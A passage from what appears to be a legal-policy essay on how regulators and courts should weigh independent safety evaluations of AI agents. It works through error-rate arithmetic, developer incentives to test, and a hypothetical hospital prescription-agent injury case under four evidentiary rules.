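The difference could be large. Suppose again that 10% of the systems sent for testing are unsafe and that the lenient evaluator passes 90% of the unsafe ones. Suppose also that it checks evidence that a system is unsafe so carefully that it wrongly fails only 0.5% of safe systems, rather than the 5% assumed earlier. Of 1,000 systems, it would then fail 10 unsafe ones and four or five safe ones. A system it fails would have about a 69% chance of being unsafe, while a system it passes would have a 9.1%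 chance, only slightly below the 10% before the test.

Whether an unfavourable report from a lenient evaluator deserves extra weight depends on why the evaluator is lenient. If it is just careless, it may fail safe systems as often as anyone, and the chance that a failed system is unsafe drops to the 18% in the earlier calculation. When companies choose the evaluator jointly, one of them may welcome a bad result, such as an insurer looking for a way out of a policy or a hospital that wants its money back. A regulator should therefore give extra weight to an unfavourable report only when the companies that chose the evaluator stood to lose from it.

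Tests also go wrong, as the faulty set-up in Irregular's exercises did. So a regulator that acts at once on an unfavourable report should act narrowly and give the developer a quick hearing. If the evaluator had reported that the prescription agent confused patients with identical names, the regulator could have ordered the hospital to have a person approve those renewals. That would have meant about 14 approvals a month, which is little extra work even if the evaluator was wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk, and an emergency order would bind the developer on receipt. A government official would still decide whether to issue the order.

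A regulator has much less reason to hurry over a favourable report than an unfavourable one. Even after accepting a favourable report, the regulator should still be able to test the agent again the following week.

### Would developers stop commissioning tests?

The fear that cautious lawyers will advise against testing is stronger under these rules, because a favourable report can still be challenged, while an unfavourable one brings in the regulator.

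The objection is fairly weak for a product that isn't yet on sale. In the earlier insurance example, an untested fault would cost whoever bears the liability an expected $80,000 a year, while finding and repairing it would cost $60,000, so the developer saves $20,000 even without a legal reward. The unfavourable report would hurt the developer in court mainly if it sold the agent without the repair, and that choice doesn't deserve legal protection. A rule barring the regulator from penalising faults that the developer reported and repaired before release would remove most of the remaining risk.

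The objection is stronger once the agent is in use. If an unfavourable report led the regulator to withdraw the agent for a month, the developer could lose far more than $20,000, and it would be better off not knowing. This is another reason for narrow orders. But hospitals and insurers may refuse to deal with an untested product. The objection disappears where the law requires an evaluation, and Illinois lawmakers voted to require one from the largest developers. It matters most for small developers whose customers don't ask for tests. There seems to be no study of how many of them this kind of rule would deter.

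Developers might also keep some of their testing secret. American litigation rules generally protect the work of an expert whom a party consults in preparing for a lawsuit but doesn't call as a witness, so a developer could have its lawyers commission tests privately and publish only a good result. The law could counter this by requiring any developer that relies on a favourable report to list every outside evaluation of the same system in the previous two years, including those it stopped early. A developer that never used a report in its defence would not have to list anything, so the rule would not discourage it from testing.

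### The hospital case under four rules

Allen also needs to show roughly how many uncertain cases the agent had that month. Her logs show 11 failures, which the standard would allow only if there were at least 2,200 such cases. Suppose the hospital sent 20,000 renewals that month and its staff testify that about one in 50 raises a real doubt about whose record is open. That makes about 400 uncertain cases and a failure rate of at least 27 per 1,000.

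If the report is relevant evidence, the developer has to persuade the jury that the agent met the standard, and the developer will fail on these figures. Allen also wins if the report creates a presumption that affects only the burden of production, because that presumption disappears once she produces her logs. Even if the presumption shifts the burden of persuasion to her, 11 failures in 400 cases should be enough. She loses only if the report is conclusive, because the court then refuses to look at the logs.

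Now suppose the developer's statistician says there were 3,000 uncertain cases, Allen's says 1,000, and the jurors can't decide between them. The developer then loses under the first two rules, and Allen loses under the third. If Allen never obtained the logs, she would lose under either presumption. If the report were merely relevant evidence, the jury would probably trust it, but could still find for her after hearing that the evaluator never tested identical names.

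| Allen's evidence | Relevant evidence | Presumption on production | Presumption on persuasion | Conclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, about 400 uncertain cases | Allen wins | Allen wins | Allen wins | Developer wins |
| Logs, number of cases in dispute | Allen wins | Allen wins | Developer wins | Developer wins |
| No logs | Developer probably wins | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer wins |

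The first two rules differ only when Allen has no evidence, so a legislature should worry more about whether injured people can get the logs than about which of the two it chooses. Shifting the burden of persuasion changes the outcome of close cases. Only a conclusive report would defeat her when her evidence is strongest.

The grounds for challenge could change these results. If the judge agrees that identical names were outside the scope of the tests, both presumptions disappear, and a judge applying a conclusive rule with the same exception would admit her logs. A time limit would also help her. If the report had expired after six months, it would have lost its special weight two months before the agent sent the prescription to the wrong pharmacy, and the developer would have had to prove under all four rules that the agent met the standard.
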